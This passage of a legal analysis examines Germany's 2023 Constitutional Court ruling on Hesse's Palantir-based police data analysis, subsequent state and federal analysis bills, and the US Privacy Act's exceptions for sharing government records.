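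Schluckebier was right about the length of the statutes. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, Schantz (2026) described the 707-page July draft as very complex. Legislatures have also struggled to keep up with the court's rulings. In 2025 the Bundestag was still considering a bill to adapt the Federal Police Act to the 2016 judgment. In June 2026 Bremen's government admitted that its intelligence law did not satisfy rulings from 2022 and 2024 and that the law's transfer rules needed a complete revision (Rathaus Bremen, 2026).

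Arzt (2025), in an opinion on the Federal Criminal Police Office Act, listed the 2016 and 2024 judgments among more than thirty decisions in which the court had objected to police or intelligence law. Experts had often predicted the result at the parliamentary hearing. Much of the delay and complexity therefore comes from governments that draft powers close to or beyond the constitutional limit and then have to repair them. This record does not show that officials cannot apply the test. They need to establish only who wants the data, for what purpose, how the state obtained it, and which facts justify the new use.

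Software can enforce the labels and record which legal basis an official selected, but auditing is harder because software cannot easily establish whether there were "specific grounds" on the day of the transfer, or whether a danger was identifiable. An auditor needs the official's written reasons, and the law has not always required even a basic record of transfers. An expert opinion submitted to the Bundestag in 2023 noted that the court had found no duty in the domestic intelligence service's rules to log transfers or name their legal basis.

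The 2016 judgment requires audits at least about every two years, which is a long interval for people who do not know that anyone has shared their data. The 2026 reform moves most data protection oversight of the services from the federal data protection commissioner to the Independent Control Council, a specialised supervisor. Hausding (2026) reports in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* that the responsible minister, Nina Warken, presented the change as stronger oversight at the bill's first reading. Görlitz thinks the council lacks the necessary technical expertise and staff. A single body could follow a record through the whole system more easily than several bodies, but only if it has people who can read the logs.

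## Hessendata and the 2023 judgment on automated data analysis

The German rules on reusing data are designed for an official who picks out a record and asks whether the new purpose justifies using it. They fit automated data analysis less well, because the software links stored records in bulk and searches them for connections, patterns or persons of interest. Hesse was the first German state to give its police a specific statutory power to do this. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the Hessian law and a near copy from Hamburg, and decided how far the older rules still work for this kind of analysis.

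### What the software joined and what it showed

In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The state parliament gave it a legal basis the following year by adding section 25a to the police law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes three databases that fed the platform automatically. POLAS held law enforcement data, and CRIME-ST held "preventive" data that officers kept for future investigations. In ComVor, the case management system, officers recorded everything they dealt with, from criminal complaints to notes on traffic accidents, along with the names of witnesses and people who had reported something.

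The police also used telephone traffic data, which shows who contacted whom and when. Some of it came from radio cell queries, which list the phones that connected to a mast. Other data came from seized phones and the force's internal message system. Officers could request files from other states, federal authorities or foreign countries and add them, but the platform did not retrieve such files automatically. Hesse told the court that it used no data from the intelligence services and that the platform had no direct connection to the internet.

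Worldcrunch describes a chief inspector in Frankfurt dragging a name onto a field called "Graph". The program then draws a web around the name, showing who phoned whom and when, which Islamist group they belong to, and who owns which cars and weapons. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) reports an example from the court hearing. Police had arrested a man suspected of blowing up cash machines after the software showed that a certain car had been near several of the crime scenes.

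At that hearing, in December 2022, the Hessian interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access to the platform and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 2,000 of these, the police wanted to avert a danger, for example to someone's life or liberty. In the other 12,000, they used it as a precaution, to prevent offences for which German law allows telephone tapping. Section 25a let them do this without showing that a danger had already emerged. The court reviewed only this precautionary power.

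### Why analysis is an interference of its own

Hamburg's government argued that a computer searching police files does the same thing as an officer looking something up, and that the ordinary rules on changes of purpose are enough, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023), the full German text of the judgment. Hesse similarly maintained that its platform only brought together data that the police already held lawfully and displayed the connections in it.

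The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that advised the court as an expert, took the opposite view. It argued that software creates new data when it links and weights records. Outsiders also cannot tell whose records a query has touched, so the club said one has to assume that a search affects everyone in the combined database.

The court held that automated data analysis interferes with the informational self-determination of everyone whose personal data it uses. One reason is that the police use the data beyond the occasion for which they collected it, which needs its own justification. The other is that they may learn things that no single file contained. The court was more cautious than the Chaos Computer Club about people whose records merely pass through the computer. It considered the interference less serious for them because the software compares most records within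 seconds and a record without a match leads to no further police action.

### Where purpose limitation falls short

The judges then explained why purpose limitation, as developed in their earlier case law, might not be enough protection on its own. Courts had developed it when people did most of the reading and linking, so officers' working hours limited what the police could find out. Automated analysis is meant to remove that limit. The court called this a legitimate aim because it makes police work more effective, but it also exposes people to new risks. Software can assemble profiles of their movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search would produce.

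The effort of combining scattered files once kept them apart, so the state now has to replace that barrier with a legal limit. The judgment also helps where hypothetical re-collection is weak, because protection now depends on what the software can derive from a record as well as on how the state obtained it. Even routine files may therefore be off limits for some kinds of analysis.

The hearing gave a more practical reason to doubt purpose limitation. Everyone who spoke on the subject agreed that the police were not applying the labels on which the rules on reuse depend. They could not have applied them in the case management system. The judges asked how officers could tell whether an entry offered a specific basis for further investigation, as the Hessian police law required. The interior ministry replied that, from a criminologist's point of view, one could never rule out that a piece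 of data might help to prevent the crimes in question. It added that nobody in the system was "uninvolved", because anyone the police had recorded was involved by virtue of the record, reasoning under which the requirement would exclude no one.

Each radio cell query yields around 100,000 pieces of data, according to the federal data protection commissioner, and Hesse's commissioner said that two years' worth was accessible. The ministry answered that it used traffic data only to avert dangers and never for precautionary analysis. The court accepted that this restriction limited the data in practice, but gave it little weight because it appeared nowhere in the law.

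### The scale of severity

Because analysis ranges from a quick lookup to the profiling of whole groups, the court set no single threshold for interference. The facts the police must establish depend on how severe the interference is, which depends mainly on the data and the methods, both of which parliament can control.

The interference becomes more serious when the software can draw on more data, more kinds of data, and data about people who have given the police no reason to take an interest in them. A legislature can reduce the interference by excluding biometric data or data from other authorities, intelligence services or social networks. It can also set short retention periods, limit access to a few trained officers, or require them to add each file by hand.

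The court assessed methods of analysis partly by how closely a search follows known facts. An officer who enters the number plate of a suspect's car is searching from a specific fact. The interference is greater when the software looks for statistical anomalies and the police learn only from the result whom they might suspect. It also matters whether the result concerns a place or a person, whether the computer only reports matches or also evaluates them, how often it errs, and whether anyone can retrace how it reached its result.

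The table lists the court's examples from least to most severe. The judges gave criteria but did not fix the exact classes, so a modest method can count as more severe if it uses a large enough pool of data.

| Type of analysis | Severity | What the law must require |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cross-check of limited data, revealing no more than officers could realistically find by hand | No significant weight of its own | Purpose limitation may be enough |
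| Identifying dangerous places without generating information about people | No significant weight of its own | Purpose limitation may be enough |
| Search based on known facts, with statutory limits on data and linking steps | Moderate | Either an identifiable danger to interests of at least considerable weight, or a lower threshold if the purpose is to protect particularly weighty interests |
| Open search of large datasets for unknown patterns | High | Identifiable danger to particularly weighty interests |
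| Scoring how dangerous individual people are | Particularly high | Identifiable danger to particularly weighty interests |
| Self-learning systems | Potentially particularly high, depending on use | Identifiable danger to particularly weighty interests where the interference is serious, and always special procedural safeguards |

Particularly weighty interests include life, physical safety, liberty and the security of the state. Important infrastructure can also qualify, but property in general does not.

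Identifiable danger is a lower threshold than imminent danger. The police need specific facts, not just general experience, that indicate what kind of incident may occur and that it will happen within a foreseeable time. The facts must also point to particular people, and the police must know enough about them to direct the measure mainly at them. The police need not know exactly how the harm would come about.

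The police may not run even the least intrusive precautionary analyses of personal data without any grounds. Open searches of large datasets are unconstitutional unless specific grounds in the individual case justify them or rules on the permitted methods limit them.

### One witness statement at two points on the scale

Anna Weber is a witness whom nobody suspects of anything. Her statement about the burglary next door would be in a case management system like ComVor.

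Suppose an officer wants to prevent further break-ins on Anna's street and enters the address of the burgled house. The software searches the burglary files and returns the one with Anna's statement. The officer could have found the same file in an archive, though it would have taken longer. If the law limited the software to such lookups, the ordinary rules on purpose and changes of purpose could be enough to protect Anna.

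Now suppose the police let the software search every case file and the radio cell data for anything unusual that might point to future attacks on cash machines. It finds that one phone was near two machines that later exploded. An old accident report connects the number with Anna's brother, and her statement shows that he is staying at her flat. The software marks the address as conspicuous and officers begin to watch it, although the brother may just drive past both machines on his way to work.

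Anna's words are the same in both cases, and the police obtained them in the same way. But in the second case, the law would have to require an identifiable danger to life or to a similarly weighty interest before the police could begin the search. The court was especially concerned about outcomes like this, in which the police direct further measures at people who have done nothing to attract their attention.

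### What the court said about self-learning systems

The court did not ban artificial intelligence from police work. It said that a self-learning system can go beyond the search profiles experienced officers would use, because it automatically refines those profiles or creates new ones, then combines them in later steps. The police might want a system for this ability, but the court considered it dangerous for the same reason. As the system departs from its original programming, it becomes harder to check how it reached a result, and state oversight may become impossible. The court cited the European Court of Justice's ruling on air passenger data on this point.

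They also warned that such systems could discriminate, and that software from private companies or foreign states might let outsiders manipulate or read police data without anyone noticing. In a reply published by the state parliament, the Hessischer Landtag, the Hessian government answered the second concern by pointing to several layers of security and a contract that guarantees the police malware-free products. The contract gives the state a claim if the supplier breaks it, but the court was worried about interference that nobody detects.

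Legislators may therefore let the police use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards that make up for the loss of scrutiny. If they want the police to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, the statute itself must expressly exclude such systems. The court added that conventional software can be just as opaque to users and to the people affected, even when every step is fixed in advance, so a government cannot avoid the problem merely by dropping the label "AI".

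### Why both laws failed

Section 25a let the police analyse "stored personal data" without specifying which data. Hamburg's version referred to data in police filing systems, but this did little to limit the data, because those systems can contain data from other authorities and even private bodies, and the police can set up new ones at short notice. Neither law distinguished suspects from witnesses or victims. The laws also did not restrict the methods of analysis, so both permitted open searches, danger scores and self-learning systems.

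Hamburg's parliament had tried to rule out the more advanced methods. During the legislative process, it replaced *Datenanalyse* (data analysis) with *Datenauswertung* (data interpretation) to show that it did not want self-learning algorithms to evaluate content on their own. The judges saw no significant difference between the two words.

Both states also argued that their police did not use everything the law allowed and that the technology for unlimited analysis did not exist. The court replied that the severity of a power depends on what the law permits, even if the police can only make full use of it once the technology improves. This may be the most durable part of the judgment, because police software keeps changing. Under the states' argument, a law that parliament passed with link charts in mind would have authorised much stronger systems later without another vote.

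Both laws permitted severe intrusions and therefore needed the strictest threshold, but they required only a "justified individual case". Hesse said at the hearing that its officers first established that someone had committed, or was suspected of having committed, a listed offence, and then asked whether similar offences were likely to follow. The court thought this practice narrowed the power and suggested that it could be a starting point for a better law with tighter limits on data and methods. But the practice appeared neither in the statute nor in any published rule. It was also weak because the police assumed that further offences were always imminent in certain fields of crime, and routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every case.

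The list of offences was a further problem because it includes preparatory acts, which are punishable before anyone is in danger. A power to prevent such acts can therefore apply before anyone has even begun preparing to cause harm.

In any new law, parliament must decide the essentials, such as which datasets the platform may include, whether they flow in automatically and how far the automation may go. The police may work out the remaining technical details, but only in general rules that they document and publish. The court required this because people rarely learn that software has analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and the administrative courts get little chance to clarify vague provisions case by case.

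### The outcome for Hamburg and Hesse

On 16 February 2023 the court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void. Hamburg had never used the power and apparently had no plans to use it soon. The court also held the Hessian power unconstitutional but let it continue until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Hessian officers used it regularly, and the court noted in their favour that they had not exploited its broader possibilities. The power to analyse data in order to avert a danger remained in force in both states.

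For the transitional period, Hesse had to meet several conditions:

- Specific facts had to support a suspicion that someone had committed a particularly serious offence, from the shorter list that applies to remote computer searches.
- The circumstances of that case had to suggest that similar offences would follow and would endanger people's lives or physical safety, or the existence or security of the state.
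- Officers had to explain in writing, in each case, why these requirements were met and why the data was suitable for preventing the expected offence.
- The analysis could not include information from bugged homes, remote searches, telephone surveillance, traffic data, long-term observation, undercover officers, informants or similarly serious interferences.

These conditions did not require an identifiable danger. The court kept Hesse's idea of inferring future crimes from past ones, but required the crimes to be more serious and excluded the most sensitive data. It said that this did not predetermine the new law, but the order shows how limits on data can be exchanged for a lower threshold for analysis.

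### What the court did not decide

The court found much of the complaints inadmissible, so it left open some questions that are central to legal firewalls. It did not decide whether the police had respected purpose limitation in practice, although it had heard about missing labels. It did not examine whether the rules on transparency and legal protection were adequate, or whether the procedural safeguards suited complex data matching and self-learning systems. It also did not rule on whether the interests the two laws protected were weighty enough.

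The reason was procedural. According to the German text, the complainants should have examined the states' general police and data protection laws more closely and shown why those laws did not already provide the safeguards they said were missing. This is a heavy burden for people challenging a secret measure, but the decision leaves them free to bring a better-prepared complaint.

Hesse's data protection commissioner had given the court extensive evidence on these points. By law, the police had to consult the commissioner before setting up the platform or substantially changing it. They did so in 2019 for five general orders covering broad types of crime, then kept working under those orders, so the consultation no longer had much effect. People could ask for the data held on them in the source databases, but apparently not for the results of the analysis. The commissioner also could not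 order the police to stop processing data, even temporarily.

The court also left open whether a law that sets the strictest threshold, an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, must still limit data and methods. A government with strong AI would gain most if no such limits were required, because in a sufficiently grave case the police could then use every record they hold and almost any kind of software, subject to purpose limitation and the general rules on safeguards.

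### How far the judgment answers each side

Hesse mainly argued that separate systems hide important evidence. In its explanatory memorandum for section 25a, the government blamed the many unconnected databases, each with its own purposes and authorised users, and cited the murders committed across Germany by the neo-Nazi group NSU, during which information had not been shared properly. The state added that officers face growing amounts of data in many formats and cannot search it by hand, especially under time pressure. The court accepted this and found that automated analysis serves a legitimate purpose and can reveal indications of serious crimes that less intrusive methods would not reveal equally well.

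The NSU example supports better cooperation in general more than it supports hessenDATA. The murders took place in several states, but the platform automatically joined only Hesse's own databases and used no data from the intelligence services. The case still shows a problem with the court's strictest threshold. When unknown offenders commit a series of murders, the police know what they fear but may be unable to name anyone to target in a search. The interim conditions suit that situation better because they start from a crime that has already happened. A permanent law could do the same if it restricted the data and methods enough, and the separate power to avert dangers may also apply. The law can therefore still allow the police to respond to such a series under the judgment, but not with an unlimited search.

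The complainants included journalists, lawyers and activists. *German Constitutional Court hears case on automated data analysis by the police* quotes one of them, the journalist Sebastian Friedrich, who sometimes attends far-right events undercover and feared that the software would place him among the extremists he was investigating. Thomas Petri, Bavaria's data protection commissioner, warned in the same report that police databases contain almost the entire population in one context or another. Sebastian Golla, who represented the complainants in the Hamburg case, thought that such software "literally invites the police user to play games" and to look for connections.

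The judgment addresses many of the complainants' fears. It recognises that analysis can turn uninvolved people into suspects, and it requires the police to show a specific reason before they use the most intrusive methods. Under this higher threshold, Friedrich's data would be analysed less often, but once there is an identifiable danger, the software may still draw the wrong conclusion from his presence at a rally. It would then help him to be able to learn of the error and correct it. The complainants had asked for duties to notify people, better rights of access, and either approval by a judge or stronger powers for the data protection authority. The court said that effective oversight requires written reasons in each case and that complex software needs safeguards against its particular errors, but it did not settle what these safeguards must be.

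Both sides presented the ruling as confirmation of their views. In *Keine Palantire für die Polizei* (2023), Dirk Peglow, head of the detectives' union BDK, wrote that the court had made clear that the police may use automated analysis to prevent serious crime. He urged every state to legislate quickly, arguing that his colleagues were fighting criminal networks with the methods of twenty years ago. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* stresses that the court treated such analysis as a new level of intrusion rather than as ordinary police work with better tools.

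Peglow is right that the court did not prohibit the technology and explicitly said that states can justify its use. His summary omits that this requires either a high threshold or a law that removes much of what makes the software attractive. HessenDATA remained in regular use after the judgment. heise online's *Palantir* later reported that 2,000 Hessian officers could use it and did so up to 15,000 times a year, by then under an amended law that GFF has also challenged.

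## German police analysis laws since 2023

The 2023 judgment led to more laws on automated data analysis. Hesse and Hamburg, which had lost the case, revised their provisions, and a wave of similar bills followed in other states and at federal level. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) sees the judgment as part of a pattern in which the court, in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the data powers of security agencies, required changes to the laws without rejecting the powers themselves. By September 2026, complaints against two of the new state laws had already reached the court.

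### What the states enacted and proposed

Hesse had to replace its old section 25a by the end of September 2023. The civil liberties group GFF challenged the replacement in June 2024. GFF argues that the new version still does not limit the source, amount or type of data the police may use. The court had named all three limits as ways to make an analysis less intrusive. GFF also considers the protection for uninvolved people too weak, especially for case management records and telephone traffic data. If GFF is right, a witness statement stored as a case management record can still end up in an analysis of someone else's crime.

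Article 61a of Bavaria's Police Tasks Act allows the police to analyse data, and they use a program based on Palantir's Gotham. *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Moini, 2025), a constitutional complaint dated 22 July 2025, challenges the article on behalf of eight complainants and objects to three separate analysis powers. GFF's *Black box Palantir* summarises the main objections, which are that the software draws connections to people never suspected of a crime and that the law provides no transparency, effective control or protection against discrimination.

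The complaint against Hesse's law mainly concerns whether a legislature must limit the data police may analyse. The Bavarian complaint focuses more on safeguards, an issue the court left undecided in 2023.

North Rhine-Westphalia passed its law before the judgment, and Bäuerle counts it among the pioneers, with Hesse and Hamburg. GFF (2022) challenged the state's provision because the police did not have to notify the people affected, and people had only weak rights to ask what the police held. GFF argued that those affected therefore had no reasonable way to defend themselves in the ordinary courts.

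Later state bills differ in how openly they describe their purpose. The Landesregierung Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) openly proposed to end a form of data separation by merging previously unconnected police data on one platform, so that officers could search it systematically. In Lower Saxony, Pfeffer (2026) told legislators that the planned section 45a was an extremely intrusive power.

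A draft law in Saxony-Anhalt distinguishes "operative" analysis of individual cases from "strategic" analysis, which would let the police use personal as well as anonymised data to look for dangerous places, crime trends and groups of offenders. The 2023 judgment treated the search for dangerous places as a minor interference only if it generates no information about people. A search for groups of offenders does generate such information, so it does not belong in the same category. GFF concluded that the draft did not adequately implement the court's standards.

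### The federal bills

The federal government wants similar powers for its own police. The previous coalition proposed a security package in 2024, after several terrorist attacks, but the package failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that the current coalition presented a new package in April 2026. It consists of a main bill for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, a companion bill on international terrorism, and a bill to amend the Code of Criminal Procedure.

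The main bill is the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026). Its section 9b would let the Federal Criminal Police Office merge and analyse data in its role as the central agency for Germany's police forces. The office would need specific facts that support one of two conclusions:

- Someone has committed a crime on the list that allows telephone tapping, and the crime is serious in the individual case.
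- A person will commit such a crime within a foreseeable time, in a way whose general nature is already clear. The crime must threaten the state, someone's life, physical safety or liberty, or valuable property that the public has an interest in preserving.

The condition for future crimes closely follows the court's definition of an identifiable danger, but it is broader on property. Property is generally not a particularly weighty interest, though the condition's reference to the public interest may limit it to things like power stations. The condition for past crimes is harder to judge because the 2023 ruling concerned prevention, not prosecution.

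The table compares the federal proposal with the state laws and drafts.

| Point | State laws and drafts | Federal draft, section 9b |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Hesse: no limit on origin, amount or type, according to GFF. Baden-Württemberg: previously unconnected police data | All data the office may access for its tasks, subject to the rules on changes of purpose |
| Methods and AI | Bavaria: program based on Gotham. Saxony-Anhalt: case analysis and "strategic" analysis | Linking, classifying, weighting and statistical evaluation, with no ban on self-learning systems |
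| Threshold | Saxony-Anhalt: separate rules for individual cases and for general crime patterns | Suspicion of a serious listed crime, or facts pointing to a future one |
| Authorisation and checks | North Rhine-Westphalia: no duty to notify and weak rights of access, according to GFF. Bavaria: no effective control, according to GFF | The office's president, a deputy or a legally qualified official gives the order. The office logs each search, but no judge approves it |

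Section 9b also contains a firewall. The software may not connect directly to internet services or to registers outside the scope of the EU directive on police data, a category that includes most civilian records. But officers may add the results of targeted queries to such registers, and the queries may be automated. For example, the office could not permanently connect its platform to the civil register, but an officer could ask the register who lives at Anna's address and add the answer to the analysis. The firewall prevents wholesale copying of civilian registers, but it protects people much less once they have attracted attention. That protection will weaken further if software can easily send such queries for every person in a large network.

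The people the office may target include suspects. They also include people it has recorded as possible witnesses, victims or contacts, unless those people's interests outweigh the state's. The bill does not exclude this second group as a whole, although the 2023 judgment treated data about such people as a reason for stricter limits.

The bill expressly aims to let the police use artificial intelligence. It requires the office to ensure that no discriminatory algorithms develop or come into use, which suggests that the software may be able to learn. It also forbids basing decisions with serious consequences for a person solely on the automated analysis. An officer who reads the result and then orders surveillance would probably satisfy this rule, even without understanding how the software produced the result. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues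 that the federal drafts leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

A separate clause lets the office train self-learning systems on personal data if it needs unaltered data or if anonymisation would take disproportionate effort. It may also send the data to private companies for this purpose, including companies abroad, provided the staff who receive it have a duty of secrecy. GFF (2026) had objected to these transfers in its opinion on the April drafts. Such transfers are an unusual change of purpose, because a person's record helps to build a tool that the police will use on other people. The recipients may use the data only for development and training, but someone has to check this, and companies abroad are difficult to inspect.

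### Where the bills stand

The Bundesrat raised no objections to the main bill on 12 June 2026, according to the Bundesregierung. The Bundestag first debated the proposals on 8 July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026), and its interior committee heard experts on all three bills on 21 September. On 20 October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned. No final vote has been reported since, so the bills remain drafts as of December 2026.

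They are easy to confuse with the new Federal Police Act, a separate bill that both chambers approved on 25 September. Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reports that the Act gives the Federal Police other new powers, including some on detention before deportation.

### How governments and police defend the powers

The federal government mainly argues that the police already hold the data lawfully and can no longer cope with its volume. It says software could show links between crimes, people and places in complex investigations into terrorism and organised crime. During an attack, software could also evaluate data fast enough to prevent further harm. The government lists no alternatives to the bill. It expects setting up the technical environment to cost about €20 million in each of 2027 and 2028, and annual running costs to rise to €27 million by 2030.

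The detectives' union BDK (2026) supports the changes to the Code of Criminal Procedure because criminals now plan and commit many offences digitally, divide the work and operate across borders. At the September hearing, Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, called the powers up to date and praised their "technology-open" wording. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP argued that authorities could retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason and under set conditions.

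Poitz has a point about the federal draft, which requires specific facts before each analysis. That is a much stricter condition than the "justified individual case" that Hesse and Hamburg once thought sufficient. Link's praise is harder to reconcile with the judgment, in which the court assessed a power by everything the statute permits. Wording that is open to any technology counts against a law because it covers future systems that parliament has not considered.

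Apart from those from the police, nearly all the experts at the hearing wanted changes. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at the federal university for public administration, said that automated analysis still needed basic groundwork. He said it was probably the most powerful instrument parliament had had to decide on in 25 years.

### Does the merged pool need its own justification?

In late August and early September 2026, lawyers debated the new rules on the legal forum Verfassungsblog. *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (Botta 2026) made the most far-reaching argument. It distinguishes between linking files for one search and merging them into a permanent pool. The pool contains data on victims, witnesses and bystanders as well as suspects, and the police create it without having to meet the threshold for an analysis. Botta considers creating the pool a serious interference in its own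 right. He argues that the existing and planned laws are unconstitutional even before anyone runs a search, because they do not say whose data may enter the pool or how long it may stay there. He had already warned of a "super-database" in a statement on Berlin's police bill.

Anna's statement, for example, would enter the pool when the police copied their case files into it, perhaps years before an officer searched it for cash machine robbers. A strict threshold for that search would not prevent the copying.

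Hesse argued to the court that the platform only brings together what the police already hold. On this view, copying a witness's statement reveals nothing new about her. The argument is reasonable if the copy is deleted whenever the original is, because the pool then keeps nothing longer than the source files. It is weaker on the question of whose data belongs in the pool. In October 2024 the court held that the police may not store even former suspects' data as a precaution without sufficient grounds to expect that it will be useful in future, and witnesses should arguably have at least as much protection.

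The federal draft partly supports Botta. Its wording could mean that the office needs specific facts before merging data as well as before analysing it, which would rule out a pool built in advance. But section 9b sets no deadline for deleting merged data, whereas the neighbouring section 9a, on searching the internet for faces, requires the office to delete the data immediately afterwards unless it provides a lead. That difference and the large annual budget suggest a standing platform more than one the office would rebuild for each case.

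### Are the limits on data and authorisation too weak?

Bergemann and Kinz (2026) make a less radical criticism in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*. They find it incomprehensible that legislatures have made so little use of the means the court gave them to limit the severity of an analysis, above all the choice of datasets.

Section 9b is a good example. The bill bans the use of data from bugged homes and remote computer searches in the face search and in training AI systems. It has no such ban for data analysis and relies on the general rules for reusing that data. Those rules are strict, but they depend on the labels, and the court heard in December 2022 that the police were not applying them. A complete ban would be simpler to enforce because technicians could keep the most sensitive files off the platform.

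Legislatures could let the police analyse a small set of data in ordinary cases and a larger set when lives are at risk. This would follow the court's scale of severity and still give the police most of what they say they need. A government might object that a missing file could be the one that prevents an attack. That is a serious argument for including some types of data, such as phone records in a kidnapping, but it does not justify treating every type alike.

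Draft section 98d of the criminal procedure bill covers biometric searches, and draft section 98e covers automated data analysis. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) argues that the thresholds are too low and that the police should need a judge's approval. Brüning adds that the bill creates the legal framework for platforms such as Gotham, so that the technology increasingly influences which patterns look suspicious and what the police investigate. Data that the Federal Criminal Police Office has merged under section 9b of the other bill could be analysed again for prosecutions under section 98e.

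There is a strong case for requiring a judge's approval for the most serious searches. Under section 9b, a legally qualified official in the office that wants the analysis can order it. Requiring a judge need not delay urgent searches. The same bill requires a court order when the office sends a face search to a body outside the EU, but in an emergency the office may begin such a search at once and has three days to obtain the court's confirmation.

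Hessian officers use their platform thousands of times a year, so a court that had to approve every search would soon rely on standard forms. A judge who sees one application also cannot easily check what data the pool contains or how the software weighs it. A data protection authority with access to the system and the power to stop it could do this better. Judges could then concentrate on open searches and on analyses aimed at people who are not suspects.

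### Restraint or template?

The judgment restrained the police. The federal government now proposes to require specific facts about a crime or a person, whereas the old state laws required very little. If the court had upheld those laws, the federal drafters would have had no reason to copy its definition of an identifiable danger.

The ruling also gave legislatures a way to defend much broader systems. A law can repeat the court's wording on the threshold, require police to log searches and train staff, and still leave the data and methods almost as open as before. Section 9b does roughly this. The court did not decide whether a power with the strictest threshold must also limit data and methods, and section 9b relies on that gap. The threshold determines when the police may search, but it does not stop them from building and paying for a platform that can search almost everything they hold.

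Legislatures also risk little by passing laws that go too far. Years pass before the court rules, and it usually lets the police continue in some form while parliament repairs the law, as it did in Hesse. By then officers have come to depend on the software and the state has paid for it. The complaints against Hesse and Bavaria also matter for other states and the federal government. If the court decides that a high threshold is enough, other legislatures can keep their broad data pools. If it also requires limits on the data, the federal government will have to redesign section 9b or defend a law that resembles one the court has just rejected.

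## The US Privacy Act and its exceptions

In the United States, the general limit on how the government reuses its records is an ordinary statute, the Privacy Act of 1974, whereas German courts and legislatures argue about how far a statute may go in allowing such reuse. US federal agencies write many of the Privacy Act's exceptions themselves.

### Whom and what the Act protects

Congress passed the Act a few months after President Nixon resigned over Watergate. Investigators had found that the White House tried to obtain its opponents' confidential tax files. Lawmakers also worried about linked computer files. The 1973 advisory committee had feared that the Social Security number would become a "standard universal identifier", a key that could join every agency's records on a person. *The Privacy Act of 1974*, a history by the American privacy group EPIC, traces many of the Act's provisions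 to that committee.

The Act protects records in a "system of records", meaning a group of files from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. Courts look at how the agency actually retrieves its files, so the main rules do not cover a collection of documents merely because someone could search it by name. This distinction made more sense when finding a name in an unindexed archive took weeks.

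The *Privacy Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) also defines an "individual" as a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. Other foreigners have no rights under it, except for citizens of certain allied countries, who were later given limited rights. If Anna Weber were an American citizen and a federal agency held her housing claim, she could invoke the Act. Her brother could not if he had no residence permit, even though a note about him in her file could lead to his deportation. The Act therefore leaves out most of the people immigration authorities want to find.

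### Disclosure without consent

An agency may not disclose a record to any person or other agency without the written consent of the person it is about. The Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) lists twelve exceptions to this rule. Several are narrow, such as the one for the National Archives, but others cover much of what governments want to do with data.

An agency may show a record to its own employees if they need it for their duties, and "agency" can mean an entire department. APDU (2026), in a brief for users of public data, explains that an FBI record stays within the agency until it leaves the Justice Department. By the same logic, an official who handles citizenship applications at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can pass a file to a deportation officer in the same department if the officer needs it. The exception also depends on who counts as an employee,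 a question that became important in 2025.

Another exception lets an agency give records to federal, state or local law enforcement. The head of the requesting agency must ask in writing and specify the part of the record wanted and the lawful enforcement activity it is for. No judge has to approve the request, and the Act sets no threshold of suspicion. The procedure resembles the one that opened census records in 1942, when a written request from an agency head was enough. But because the request must specify part of a record, the procedure suits an inquiry about one suspect much better than a demand for a whole database.

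For regular or large transfers, agencies usually rely on the routine use exception. A routine use is a disclosure outside the agency for a purpose "compatible" with the one for which the agency collected the record. Despite its name, the term does not refer to an agency's everyday work.

### How an agency creates a routine use

An agency that wants to start sending records to a new recipient takes these steps:

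1. It drafts a description of the recipients and the purpose, and decides that this purpose is compatible with the original one.
2. It reports any significant change to the White House budget office and to committees in both houses of Congress. The committees can object but have no veto.
3. It publishes the new use in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, at least 30 days before it begins, and invites written comments.
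4. It considers the comments, after which it may go ahead without changing anything.
5. It tells people about the routine use when it asks them for information, and keeps an account of each disclosure.

The housing agency could easily argue that sending Anna's claim to auditors who look for benefit fraud is compatible, since it collected the data to pay the right people the right amount. Sending the claim to immigration police is harder to defend. *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989) concerned a similarly doubtful disclosure, in which Navy investigators had sent a file on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, another federal agency. A federal appeals court held that compatibility requires "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the purpose of collection and the purpose of disclosure.

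That standard could stop much data sharing if courts applied it often. In practice, the agency judges compatibility first, and many notices contain a broad clause that allows disclosure to law enforcement whenever a record suggests that someone has broken the law. APDU rightly points out that a published routine use also binds the agency, which may not send the data to recipients or for purposes that the wording does not cover. But the agency can change those limits by publishing new wording.

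### The 1988 rules on computer matching

In the late 1970s and 1980s, agencies justified bulk comparisons of benefit and payroll files as routine uses. Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act to impose stricter requirements on computer matching.

The agencies involved must sign a written agreement that states the purpose and legal authority of the match, the records it uses, the expected results and a specific estimate of any savings. It must also say how they will verify the results, secure the data and destroy it when they no longer need it. Each federal agency involved has an internal Data Integrity Board that must approve the agreement, made up of senior officials and the inspector general if the agency has one. An agreement lasts at most 18 months, and the board can extend it for up to one more year if the match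 does not change.

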